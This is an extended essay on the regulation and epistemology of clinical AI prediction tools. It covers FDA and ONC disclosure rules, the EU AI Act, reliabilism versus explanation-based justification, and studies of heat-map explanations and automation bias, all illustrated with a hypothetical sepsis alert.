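Many of the prediction tools built into electronic records never go through FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that it does not analyse medical images or signals. Another is that health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the FDA advised developers to meet this requirement by describing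 in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians could judge whether the data represented their own patients.

Until January 2026, the FDA treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under its revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Independent review is still one of those conditions, because Congress wrote it into the statute and the FDA can change only how it interprets and enforces the statute. That condition now matters more, because a doctor given a single recommendation can accept it without having to think about which option to choose.

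The value of independent review depends on what the clinician can see. If the sepsis alert displays the blood results that raised a patient's score, a doctor can compare them with the chart and may notice an error. But the doctor would need details of the validation study to learn that it included hardly any patients on dialysis.

A second US rule, HTI-1 (2023), dealt with such details directly. It was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic record software, and it required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. Hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to some Medicare payments. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the rule as the closest the United States had come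 to requiring a model card, a standard fact sheet about an AI model.

The attributes covered much of a tool's operating conditions. They included the intended use and patient population, uses outside the tool's scope, the training data, external validation, performance measures and the maintenance schedule. The information had to be in plain language and available to users on the screen or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). Developers also had to identify and reduce the risks of their predictive tools.

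These duties began in January 2025 and are about to end. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025, as part of a wider deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The final rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC kept more than half of what it had proposed to remove, including the privacy and security criteria, but The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* confirms that the rule removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duties.

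Hospital and physician groups had opposed this part of the proposal. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) warned of weaker trust among clinicians and higher liability costs. If ONC thought the existing scheme needed improvement, the college wanted a replacement with stricter oversight for riskier tools.

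Vendors may still publish the information under the new rule, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it will have to require it in the contract. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their software agreements for this reason. ONC has left open whether its next rule, HTI-6, will return to AI oversight, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

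The European Union, by contrast, is slowly moving toward more disclosure. Article 13 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give instructions for use to "deployers", which in medicine will usually mean hospitals. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must cover performance in specific groups of patients only "when appropriate", which leaves room for argument about whether to include information that a doctor treating an unusual patient would want.

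Under the Act as originally passed, these duties would start to apply to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. Either way, a hospital can't yet invoke Article 13 against a vendor, though EU medical device law already requires instructions for use.

### Who can use a fact sheet?

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers "show me the source attributes!" By October 2026, ONC was justifying the attributes' removal partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. It also cited the cost to developers, and argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

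The claim about clinicians is believable, although it came from developers, who pay to produce the cards. It is weaker as an argument for repeal. A model's card is the same for every patient until the model changes, so clinicians have little reason to open it at every alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that some commenters on the proposal made a similar point, and that they saw the main readers as the hospital staff responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Figures on how often clinicians open a card at the bedside don't show whether those staff used it.

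The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) is meant to help doctors without deep technical knowledge assess AI tools. The association wrote it with specialist medical societies and updated it in February 2026. The guide's questions cover five areas: the tool's purpose and users, its training and validation data, its risks, its performance, and how it fits into daily work and who will monitor it.

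The guide is good at teaching doctors to notice missing information. It advises them to be wary if a vendor calls a tool "validated" without explaining how, lists no exclusions, or claims to have found no notable bias without giving results for subgroups. It also advises them to ask how many separate patients the data included, since one patient can contribute many records, and how the hospital will learn about updates.

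These questions are hard to answer because many of the answers depend on the hospital as much as on the model. Suppose the vendor of the invented sepsis alert publishes an excellent fact sheet that gives the sensitivity, the specificity and the 5% prevalence in the test hospitals, and explains that staff there took blood within an hour of arrival. To use it, a doctor would also need to know how common sepsis is on their own ward and how soon after arrival the nurses there usually take blood, and few doctors could give either figure.

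The hospital can look up the 31 attributes. Before the alert is switched on, a committee with access to the records could find that only 1% of the ward's patients develop sepsis, and work out that about 7.5% of flagged patients would have it instead of 30%. It could ask the vendor for results on dialysis patients, or test the alert on the hospital's own. Then it could put the findings where a nurse will see them, for example in a line beside the alert warning that nobody has tested it on patients receiving dialysis. A nurse on a night shift would find that line more useful than the full list of attributes.

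Committees need the information again after the purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their contracts, request them again with every update, and keep their own record of the alerts that staff override. A large health system can do this, but a small hospital has less power to bargain with a vendor and may have nobody who can run the tests. Leaders in the UPMC survey reported resources, time and specialist staff as their main shortages, and Nong and colleagues had already found local testing less common in hospitals with lower margins. The end of the source-attribute requirement will probably hurt these hospitals most, because a standard disclosure gave them information they would otherwise have to negotiate for.

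Full disclosure can cover only the tests that have been run, and a committee can't examine each patient in advance. The committee can warn staff about patients on dialysis, and perhaps about those on steroids, but a woman who is on both and has just had surgery may belong to a group too small for the vendor or the hospital to have tested. When the alert goes off for her, the doctor may have read all the available information and still have only the model's record with other patients to judge it by.

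## Does a good track record justify relying on a single output?

Some philosophers think that a model's record with other patients can be enough. On the Validation View, validation to accepted medical standards justifies using a model's output even if nobody can explain why the model produced it. (The rival Explanation View requires an explanation as well.)

### Trusting what works

The Validation View draws on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of justified belief. As Vandenburgh explains in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high probability of producing true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. A nurse who reads 39°C on a thermometer is justified in believing that the patient has a fever without knowing how the thermometer works, because thermometers of that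 kind are nearly always right.

Durán and Jongsma defend a version of this theory for software, called computational reliabilism. They imagine an AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses by steps no human could follow. Staff are justified in trusting a dose, they argue, if the system gets doses right most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

- comparisons of its results with known solutions and with real data
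- checks on whether a result is only a by-product of the model's simplifications
- the history of successes and failures with such systems
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Nobody has to see inside the system to gather any of this evidence.

Doctors already rely on many drugs because of their track record. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes how the philosopher Alex John London compared these drugs with medical AI in 2019. London argued that medical knowledge is often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" because doctors know that a treatment and a benefit go together without knowing what connects them. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers still disagree about why lithium steadies mood. Patients were right to take these drugs, because experience and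 trials showed that they worked. It is hard to see why a model should need more than that.

Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting explanations that seemed good. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they believed that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. This theory was easy to understand, but trials eventually showed that patients who had smaller operations survived just as long, which meant the larger operations had harmed a great many women unnecessarily.

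A doctor who ignores an unexplained alert usually relies on their own judgement instead. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. Nobody can inspect the workings of a doctor's intuition either. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two methods because nobody can explain it, some patients will be worse off.

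This is a strong case, but it depends heavily on what "reliable" means. The invented sepsis alert gives the right answer for 895 of 1,000 patients (40 with sepsis and 855 without). A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 950. If reliability meant only the share of right answers, that program would be more reliable than the alert, even though it would miss every case of sepsis. Vandenburgh makes the same point about a disease that affects 2% of patients. Defenders of the Validation View can reply that hospitals should look at sensitivity and specificity separately, which would reveal the missed cases. But a similar problem arises when patients differ in ways the test results don't separate.

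### Reliable for whom?

Suppose a developer tests a second hypothetical model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are on dialysis. The model predicts whether a patient has a serious infection.

| Group | Patients | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on dialysis | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| On dialysis | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 90%. But a doctor with a dialysis patient should use the 52%, which is about as good as tossing a coin, because the 90% is an average over patients who are mostly unlike this one. The 52% is imprecise because it comes from only 50 dialysis patients (95% confidence interval about 39% to 65%), but even the top of that range is far below 92%.

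This is the reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. Estimating the probability of a single event requires placing it in a class of similar events, but every event belongs to many classes with different probabilities. The woman on dialysis from the sepsis example is also a 70-year-old, an inpatient and a patient taking steroids. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That favours the 52% for dialysis patients over the 90%, but narrowing the class further soon leaves too few patients. If three of the 50 dialysis patients in the test also took steroids and the model was right about two of them, the resulting 67% would be of almost no use to the doctor.

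Risk models have this problem too. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, a 2010 paper on medical risk estimates, cites a comparison in which equally valid models gave divergent predictions of death after a heart attack. The models sort patients by different characteristics, so they put the same person in different classes. A patient's 12% risk therefore depends on the model used, unlike their weight, which two working scales should agree on.

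Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) follows Alan Hájek in separating a metaphysical version, about which class gives an event its true probability, from an epistemological one, in which the relevant information exists but a person can't get it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no real problem because people construct probabilities rather than discover them. That may resolve the metaphysical version, but a doctor still has to decide whether 90% or 52% is the better guide to the patient in bed six.

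Now suppose the developer never recorded who was on dialysis. The model would still be right about 26 of those 50 patients, but nobody would know, and the only published figure would be 90%. That figure is consistent with any accuracy in the dialysis group, because the group makes up only a twentieth of the test. If the model had been wrong about all 50, it could still have reached 90% overall by being right about 900 of the other 950 (94.7%). If it had been right about all 50, it would have needed only 850 of the others (89.5%).

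Reliabilism doesn't clearly settle whether the doctor's belief is justified. If the process that produces the belief is "using this model", it is right 90% of the time and the belief looks justified. If the process is "using this model on dialysis patients", it is right 52% of the time and the belief isn't justified, even though nobody could have known. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and reliabilists need a principled way to choose among the descriptions. Durán and Jongsma accept that a medical AI system's reliability varies between institutions. They mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the New York hospital that helped to train it and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. If reliability can vary by hospital, it can also vary by patient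 group.

Hospitals can't solve the problem by demanding good results in every group. Hu (2024) shows why in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a paper on fairness in risk scores. For any model that makes mistakes, one can define a group consisting of exactly the people it gets wrong. Only a perfect model could be well calibrated in every group, so requiring this would mean rejecting every model, blood test and doctor.

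However, a missing accuracy figure matters more for some groups than for others. Doctors needn't worry that developers don't report accuracy for patients born on a Tuesday, because nothing in medicine suggests that the day of birth affects the signs of infection. But doctors know that dialysis patients often have unusual blood results. Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is usually high in these patients whether or not they have an infection, so a model that treats high creatinine as a sign of organ damage may score them inaccurately. This gives the doctor a specific reason to think that the 90% doesn't apply to dialysis patients, even though the developer didn't measure accuracy for them separately.

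When no such reason exists, it is reasonable to use the overall figure, which is often the best one available. The figure deserves less confidence for a machine-learning model than for a simple blood test, because a model's output can depend on things no doctor would think to ask about, such as the type of scanner.

### Being right by luck

A model can also be right about a patient for reasons that have little to do with the patient's illness. Vandenburgh compares this to a stopped clock that shows 8:14. Someone who looks at it at 8:14 forms a true belief and has good grounds for it, since clocks are usually right. But they don't know the time, because they would have been wrong if they had looked a minute later. Many philosophers deal with such cases by adding a safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been wrong, meaning that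 it is also true in similar situations where they would still hold it.

Vandenburgh argues that a model deserves trust only if its users can know that its outputs are correct, which requires the outputs to be safe, meaning they could not easily have been wrong. For example, a model that detects Covid-19 partly from how much space an X-ray shows above the patient's shoulders might be right most of the time, but it could easily give the same answer for a healthy person who stood in the same position. Researchers can test for this with artificial images. DeGrave and colleagues, who exposed shortcuts in Covid-19 models, combined healthy lungs with background features from infected patients' X-rays, and performance got worse.

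A model's outputs can also be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid-19 detector that can't tell the disease from SARS, a related infection. This does no harm where nobody has SARS. But in a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct answers don't give doctors knowledge, because a patient with the same result could easily have had SARS. Goldman described a similar case in 1976, in which a driver in a region full of fake barns, which are just painted fronts, happens to look at a real one. The driver's eyesight is normal, but it is a poor way to identify barns in that region.

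Vandenburgh's argument doesn't require models to be explainable. He illustrates this with a tiny model whose job is to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, again 0 or 1, and calculates

$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

The model outputs *x* = 1 whenever *z* is above 0.5. *z* is always 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1. An explanation of the model would list *y* as an influence, which would look bad, but *y* can never change the answer. Safety depends on whether an irrelevant feature could make the output wrong, and testers can check that by changing the feature and running the model again.

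Knowledge is too high a standard for acting in medicine, though. Vandenburgh relies on the idea that people should act on a claim only when they know it is true, and supports it with a legal example in which a court shouldn't hold a bus company liable for a crash merely because it runs 80% of the buses in town. But doctors act to prevent harm, not to assign blame as courts do. Taking blood cultures after a sepsis alert can be right even though the patient probably doesn't have sepsis.

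A weaker version of the argument survives this objection. The doctor needs a sound belief about the probability, and that belief can also be true by luck. Suppose a nurse on the ward where 5% of patients have sepsis believes the alert's positive predictive value is 30% because the vendor's leaflet says so, and nobody has checked how common sepsis is there. The nurse's belief is true by luck, like the belief of the person who looks at the stopped clock at 8:14. On the ward where only 1% have sepsis, the same leaflet would have led to the same belief, which would have been wrong by a factor of four.

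### What drug trials validate

The comparison with drugs is the most persuasive part of the Validation View, but it depends on what trials show about a drug. London addressed this several years before applying the comparison to AI. Kimmelman and London (2015) argue in *The Structure of Clinical Translation* that a drug alone doesn't treat anything. It is a chemical that can help or poison people depending on how doctors use it. Trials validate, and regulators approve, the whole intervention ensemble, including the dose, schedule, type of patient, other treatments and precautions.

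Jonathan Kimmelman introduced the term in *A theoretical framework for early human studies* (2012). He sorts the parts of an ensemble into three groups. Treatment includes the dose, the timing and any monitoring for side effects. Population includes the diagnosis, age and reasons not to give the drug. Outcome covers what the drug is supposed to achieve and for how long. Researchers look for the best value of each part and the boundary beyond which the drug stops being useful. For example, a drug that protects the brain after a stroke might work best within three hours, but doctors also need to know whether it is still worth giving after six.

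Researchers usually have to cross a boundary to find it. In early trials they raise the dose until some patients have side effects they can't tolerate, and they give the drug to people with different diseases, most of whom it won't help. Kimmelman and London therefore regard many failed trials as useful. Their main example is sunitinib, a cancer drug. In one early trial it failed against leukaemia. In another, with patients who had various solid tumours, the six people who responded all had one of three kinds of cancer. From those trials, doctors learned whom to treat and the limits on dose and schedule.

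Lithium is often cited as a drug that works for reasons no one fully understands, but psychiatrists know the range of blood levels in which it helps, the level above which it becomes toxic, and the danger of giving it to someone with failing kidneys. They test patients' blood regularly to keep lithium levels within the range. Without knowledge of these limits, lithium would be too dangerous to prescribe, however many people it had helped.

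### Carrying the ensemble over to AI

London has since applied the same standard to medical AI in a paper he co-wrote, *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists six elements that a model needs around it and illustrates them with IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause. Primary care clinics use it to decide which patients should see an eye specialist.

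| Element | What it sets out | Position for IDx-DR in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | How the system is supposed to help | Earlier referral and treatment, but nobody had tested whether patients did better |
| Task and outcome | What the system does and what staff do with the result | Refer patients with more than mild disease to a specialist; rescreen the others later |
| Performance threshold | How good is good enough | At least 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity required; 87% and 90% achieved |
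| Performance across subgroups | Whether results hold for different patients | Similar by sex, race and ethnicity; specificity slightly higher in people over 65 |
| Use parameters and limitations | Where performance holds and where it is likely to fall | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, a standard camera, and staff with four hours' training |
| Monitoring | How staff would notice a decline | The software does not change after release; no published monitoring plan found |

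The fifth element closely matches a model's operating conditions. A clinic can use that row to check whether it has the right camera, staff and patients. The pass mark in the threshold row also had a basis in evidence, because earlier studies had found that eye specialists caught only 33% to 73% of cases under similar conditions.

The table doesn't explain why the system classifies a particular photograph as positive. McCradden and colleagues consider explanations desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible use. They think clinicians need to know when a tool works well, when it doesn't, and how it compares with the alternatives.

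Even with a system this well documented, a clinic has more to check. The system's positive predictive value was 73% in a trial where 24% of patients had the disease. In a clinic where 5% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 31%. The first and last rows of the table also contain gaps. McCradden and colleagues note these gaps and say they chose IDx-DR because so much had been published about it, not to endorse it. They had not tested whether their framework leads clinicians to use AI better.

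The ensemble includes people as well as facts about the software. McCradden and colleagues cite research that found Sepsis Watch, a sepsis alert system, depended heavily on nurses whose job was to get the treating doctors to notice and respond to its alerts. A hospital that bought the same software without giving anyone that job would have a different intervention, and the first hospital's results would be weak evidence about it.

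### Reliable here, reliable there

Ratti and Zuchowski's main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of reliability. A system has ensemble-reliability if it consistently gives adequate outputs in the setting where its developers built and tested it. It has use-reliability if it does so in a new setting. Good test results directly support a claim of ensemble-reliability, but they support a claim of use-reliability only if someone can compare the two settings and find them alike in the ways that matter.

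They propose that developers document three things to make that comparison possible. The first is what they call the boundaries of reliability, which include the intended users, the equipment, and the source and quality of the data. The second is performance, with separate results for important subgroups and reasons for choosing the measures. The third is function, meaning what the system is for and whether its outputs can serve that purpose.

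The third is easy to overlook. A well-known model for pneumonia patients rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others. It was right, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved them. The model reliably forecast who would die under normal care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. Ratti and Zuchowski think doctors could have seen this if they knew that the data reflected the treatment patients had received, even without a more explainable model.

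Knowledge of the subject can also expose a false track record. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a 2020 study in which a model seemed to identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Other researchers showed in 2023 that the result came from errors in the data, including human DNA that the databases had labelled as microbial. The microbes that the model relied on had offered clues, since some had never been found in people and a few live only in extreme environments.

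Drugs and AI models are both hard to explain, and trials have turned out to be a good way of dealing with that for drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski treat this comparison as a guide to what researchers should try, not as proof that similar trials must work for AI.

Even if it is only a guide, the comparison with drugs supports using models that nobody can explain, because doctors rightly use unexplained drugs. But doctors aren't supposed to use drugs whose limits nobody knows, so the comparison doesn't justify using models that way. Someone who cites lithium to defend the sepsis alert should be able to say what corresponds to lithium's safe range and kidney warning. If the vendor has tested the alert only on "adult inpatients" in general, there is no equivalent of either.

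### But doctors prescribe off-label

A defender of the alert can object that the limits on drug use are less clear than this suggests. Doctors often prescribe off-label, meaning for a disease, patient or dose that the regulator has not approved. In 2015, Kimmelman and London cited an estimate that half of all cancer drugs are prescribed off-label. Trials also tend to leave out people who are very old, have several illnesses or take several drugs, though many hospital patients fit that description. If doctors may give the woman on dialysis a drug that nobody tested on people like her, it seems unfair to forbid them to use an alert with the same gap in its testing.

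The objection is right that a strict ban would be a mistake. Drug labels can be too narrow, as with cetuximab, a treatment for bowel cancer. The drug blocks a protein called EGFR, so researchers ran all the trials before approval on patients whose tumours carried that protein, and the label specified the same group. Some hospitals gave it to other patients anyway, and their records showed that whether the drug worked did not depend on the protein. Doctors who followed the label strictly would have withheld the drug from people it could help. Kimmelman blames the developers for never testing it outside the original group.

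However, doctors who prescribe off-label usually rely on theories of how the drug works and how the disease develops, as Kimmelman and London explain. In 2005, doctors in Ireland gave sunitinib to a patient with advanced thyroid cancer. They knew that it blocked a protein involved in some thyroid cancers, and trials had shown that it damaged thyroid tissue as a side effect. The patient responded, and trials were under way within two years. Such reasoning can also fail. Developers expected sunitinib to work in bowel cancer because another drug that cuts off tumours' blood supply had done so, but sunitinib never worked there.

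A doctor has much less to go on when using a model outside its tested range than when adjusting a drug dose for an unusual patient. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a doctor prescribing one to a dialysis patient can use pharmacology to choose a lower dose or a longer gap between doses, and can often check the adjustment with a blood test. Doctors have no comparable theory for how far to adjust a dialysis patient's sepsis score. They may suspect that the score is too high because of the patient's creatinine, or too low because steroids are suppressing a fever, but they have no way to combine the two effects.

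Doctors can also usually watch what a drug does and stop it if the patient gets worse. They can't check a single alert this way, because by the time test results show whether the patient had sepsis, they have already decided whether to treat her. A hospital could record how the alert performs on many such patients and learn from the results, much as the Irish case led to trials, but that would help later patients more than this one.

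Off-label prescribing also depends on there being a label. A doctor who prescribes sunitinib for thyroid cancer knows what the regulator approved it for and can tell the patient that this use is different. If nobody has stated or tested an alert's limits, the doctor can't tell whether a patient is outside them, so can't take extra care or warn anyone.

The precedent of off-label prescribing therefore supports using the alert on a patient slightly older than anyone in the test, if nothing suggests that a few extra years change the signs of sepsis. It gives much less support for using the alert on the woman on dialysis, because the doctor has good medical reasons to expect her score to be wrong and cannot tell by how much.

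## Can an explanation or the clinician's own judgement fill the gap?

When the sepsis alert goes off for the woman on dialysis, her doctor may suspect that her kidney failure, rather than an infection, has raised the score. An explanation of the score might show whether the doctor is right. Without one, the doctor could still examine her and overrule the alert if it seemed wrong. Regulators and hospitals rely on both safeguards, and researchers have tested how well each works.

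### The case for requiring an explanation

On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a model's output only if they know why the model produced it, even if the model has a good track record. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends this view by appealing to shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient weigh the options together. In an example he borrows from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, a model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and it lists the expected side effects. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, but her doctor can reply only that the model is usually right, so she can't weigh the recommendation against what matters to her.

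Holm accepts that validation can justify a doctor in thinking that a model is right, and that some decisions need nothing more. His argument for requiring an explanation rests on the patient's part in the decision. It is therefore strong for planned cancer surgery but much weaker for the sepsis alert, because a confused patient with falling blood pressure can't compare options and the doctor has little time to discuss them.

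Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, goes further and thinks doctors must be able to explain every diagnosis and treatment they recommend, partly because patients who understand an upsetting diagnosis are less likely to deny it and more likely to persist with an unpleasant treatment. He would let doctors use an unexplained output only when a patient's situation is desperate or when they can confirm the output independently, as a writer can see that a spellchecker's correction is right. The second exception covers many X-rays but fits sepsis poorly, because blood cultures usually take a day or more to grow.

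Both arguments concern what doctors owe their patients, and neither shows that an explained output is more likely to be correct. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* points out that a wrong output can come with a sensible explanation, and that doctors can look at how developers built and tested a model to judge whether it suits their patients. The paper reviews 34 publications on whether explanations are necessary and finds no consensus and no movement towards one over time.

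### How software explains itself

Some models, such as a simple points score, need no separate explanation because a doctor can add up the points. But developers often use models far too complex for that. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes how software usually explains them. A second, simpler program learns to imitate the complex model's outputs, and the user sees the simpler program's reasons. The imitation can't be perfect, because then the simpler program could replace the complex model. Users may therefore read reasons that had nothing to do with the output, which leaves them with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in an image may also produce a very different explanation.

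For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues objected in 2021 that doctors have to guess what the colours mean. If a heat map highlights the bottom of the left lung, the model may have responded to a shadow there or to the brightness of the film. A radiologist who has noticed the shadow will probably assume the model responded to it.

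Holm replies that imperfect explanations can still be genuine. The ideal gas law helps people understand gases even though it simplifies how they behave. But physicists know the law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, and doctors have no comparable guide to when a heat map stops matching the model it describes. Holm accepts that developers still have to bring explanations up to the standard of tested scientific models.

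The objection about guessing applies less to models that use patient records. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a glucose level, unlike a single pixel, means something by itself. A doctor who learns that glucose drove a prediction can ask whether that makes sense for this patient.

### What an explanation could reveal

Suppose the sepsis alert lists the results that contributed most to each score, and the list for the woman on dialysis begins with creatinine and white cell count. Her doctor knows that kidney failure and steroids could explain both. The list is useful because it gives the doctor a specific reason to put less weight on the alert, which the published sensitivity and specificity could not do.

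But the list doesn't show how much less weight to give the alert. It doesn't show how often the alert is right for patients on dialysis, or whether the vendor tested it on any. It also doesn't show how common sepsis is on the ward. If two patients had identical results, one on a ward where sepsis is common and the other on a ward where it is rare, they would get identical explanations, although the second patient's alert is far more likely to be false. And if the alert doesn't fire because steroids hid a fever, there may be no explanation to read.

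Explanations are better at exposing faults in a model as a whole. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hundreds of details in patients' records. Researchers examined what influenced the model and found that a visit from a priest was a strong sign of imminent death. Predictions based on these visits might be accurate in the hospital that supplied the data but could fail where priests visit at other times. Similar methods helped expose the Covid-19 models that relied on lettering at the edge of X-rays.

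In these cases, researchers with time to investigate were looking for faults. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi recommends using explanations in this way, to audit and monitor models. A developer who discovers that the model relies on the priest can remove that detail before any doctor sees a prediction, but a doctor at the bedside sees one patient's explanation and has to decide quickly whether it looks odd.

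### Do explanations help doctors spot a bad model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heat maps.

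One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and expected participants to notice them.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

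| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered participants' accuracy far more than the accurate models raised it. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss.

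The experiment shows that doctors can miss a fault even when it is visible. It tested only heat maps, so it doesn't show that every kind of explanation fails. A list of blood results might have been easier to question. The participants were also younger than average and were answering a survey, not treating patients.

Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate with both predictions and heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that a study of skin lesions in *Nature Medicine* suggests explanations can sometimes do more harm than good by making an output too persuasive.

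### Knowing when to overrule

If explanations won't reliably expose errors, doctors might catch them with their own judgement, but recognising which outputs are wrong is difficult.

The hypothetical infection model described earlier was right about 90% of patients. Imagine a doctor who judges the same patients without it and is right about 80%. For every 100 patients, the results might look like this:

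| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 22 of the 100 patients. A doctor who always overrules the model gets 80 patients right overall, the same as without the model, and one who always defers gets 90 right, the same as the model alone. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would get about 85 right, and choosing correctly every time would get 96. To do better than the model alone, the doctor has to choose correctly in at least 17 of the 22 disagreements. Both get another four patients wrong, and because they agree on these, nothing prompts the doctor to look again.

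This model was right about only 52% of dialysis patients, so a doctor who is right about 70% of them should stop deferring to it in that group. But if the developer never reported results for dialysis patients, the doctor can't tell that the model is less accurate than they are. Few doctors know their own accuracy with such patients either, because they may have treated only a handful and don't always learn whether they were right.

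### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments have repeatedly found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should lead one to reject it. One of the clearest is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

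| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The comparison may exaggerate the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions could have raised the figures in the middle column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

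Wrong advice from people can cause the same problem. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried.

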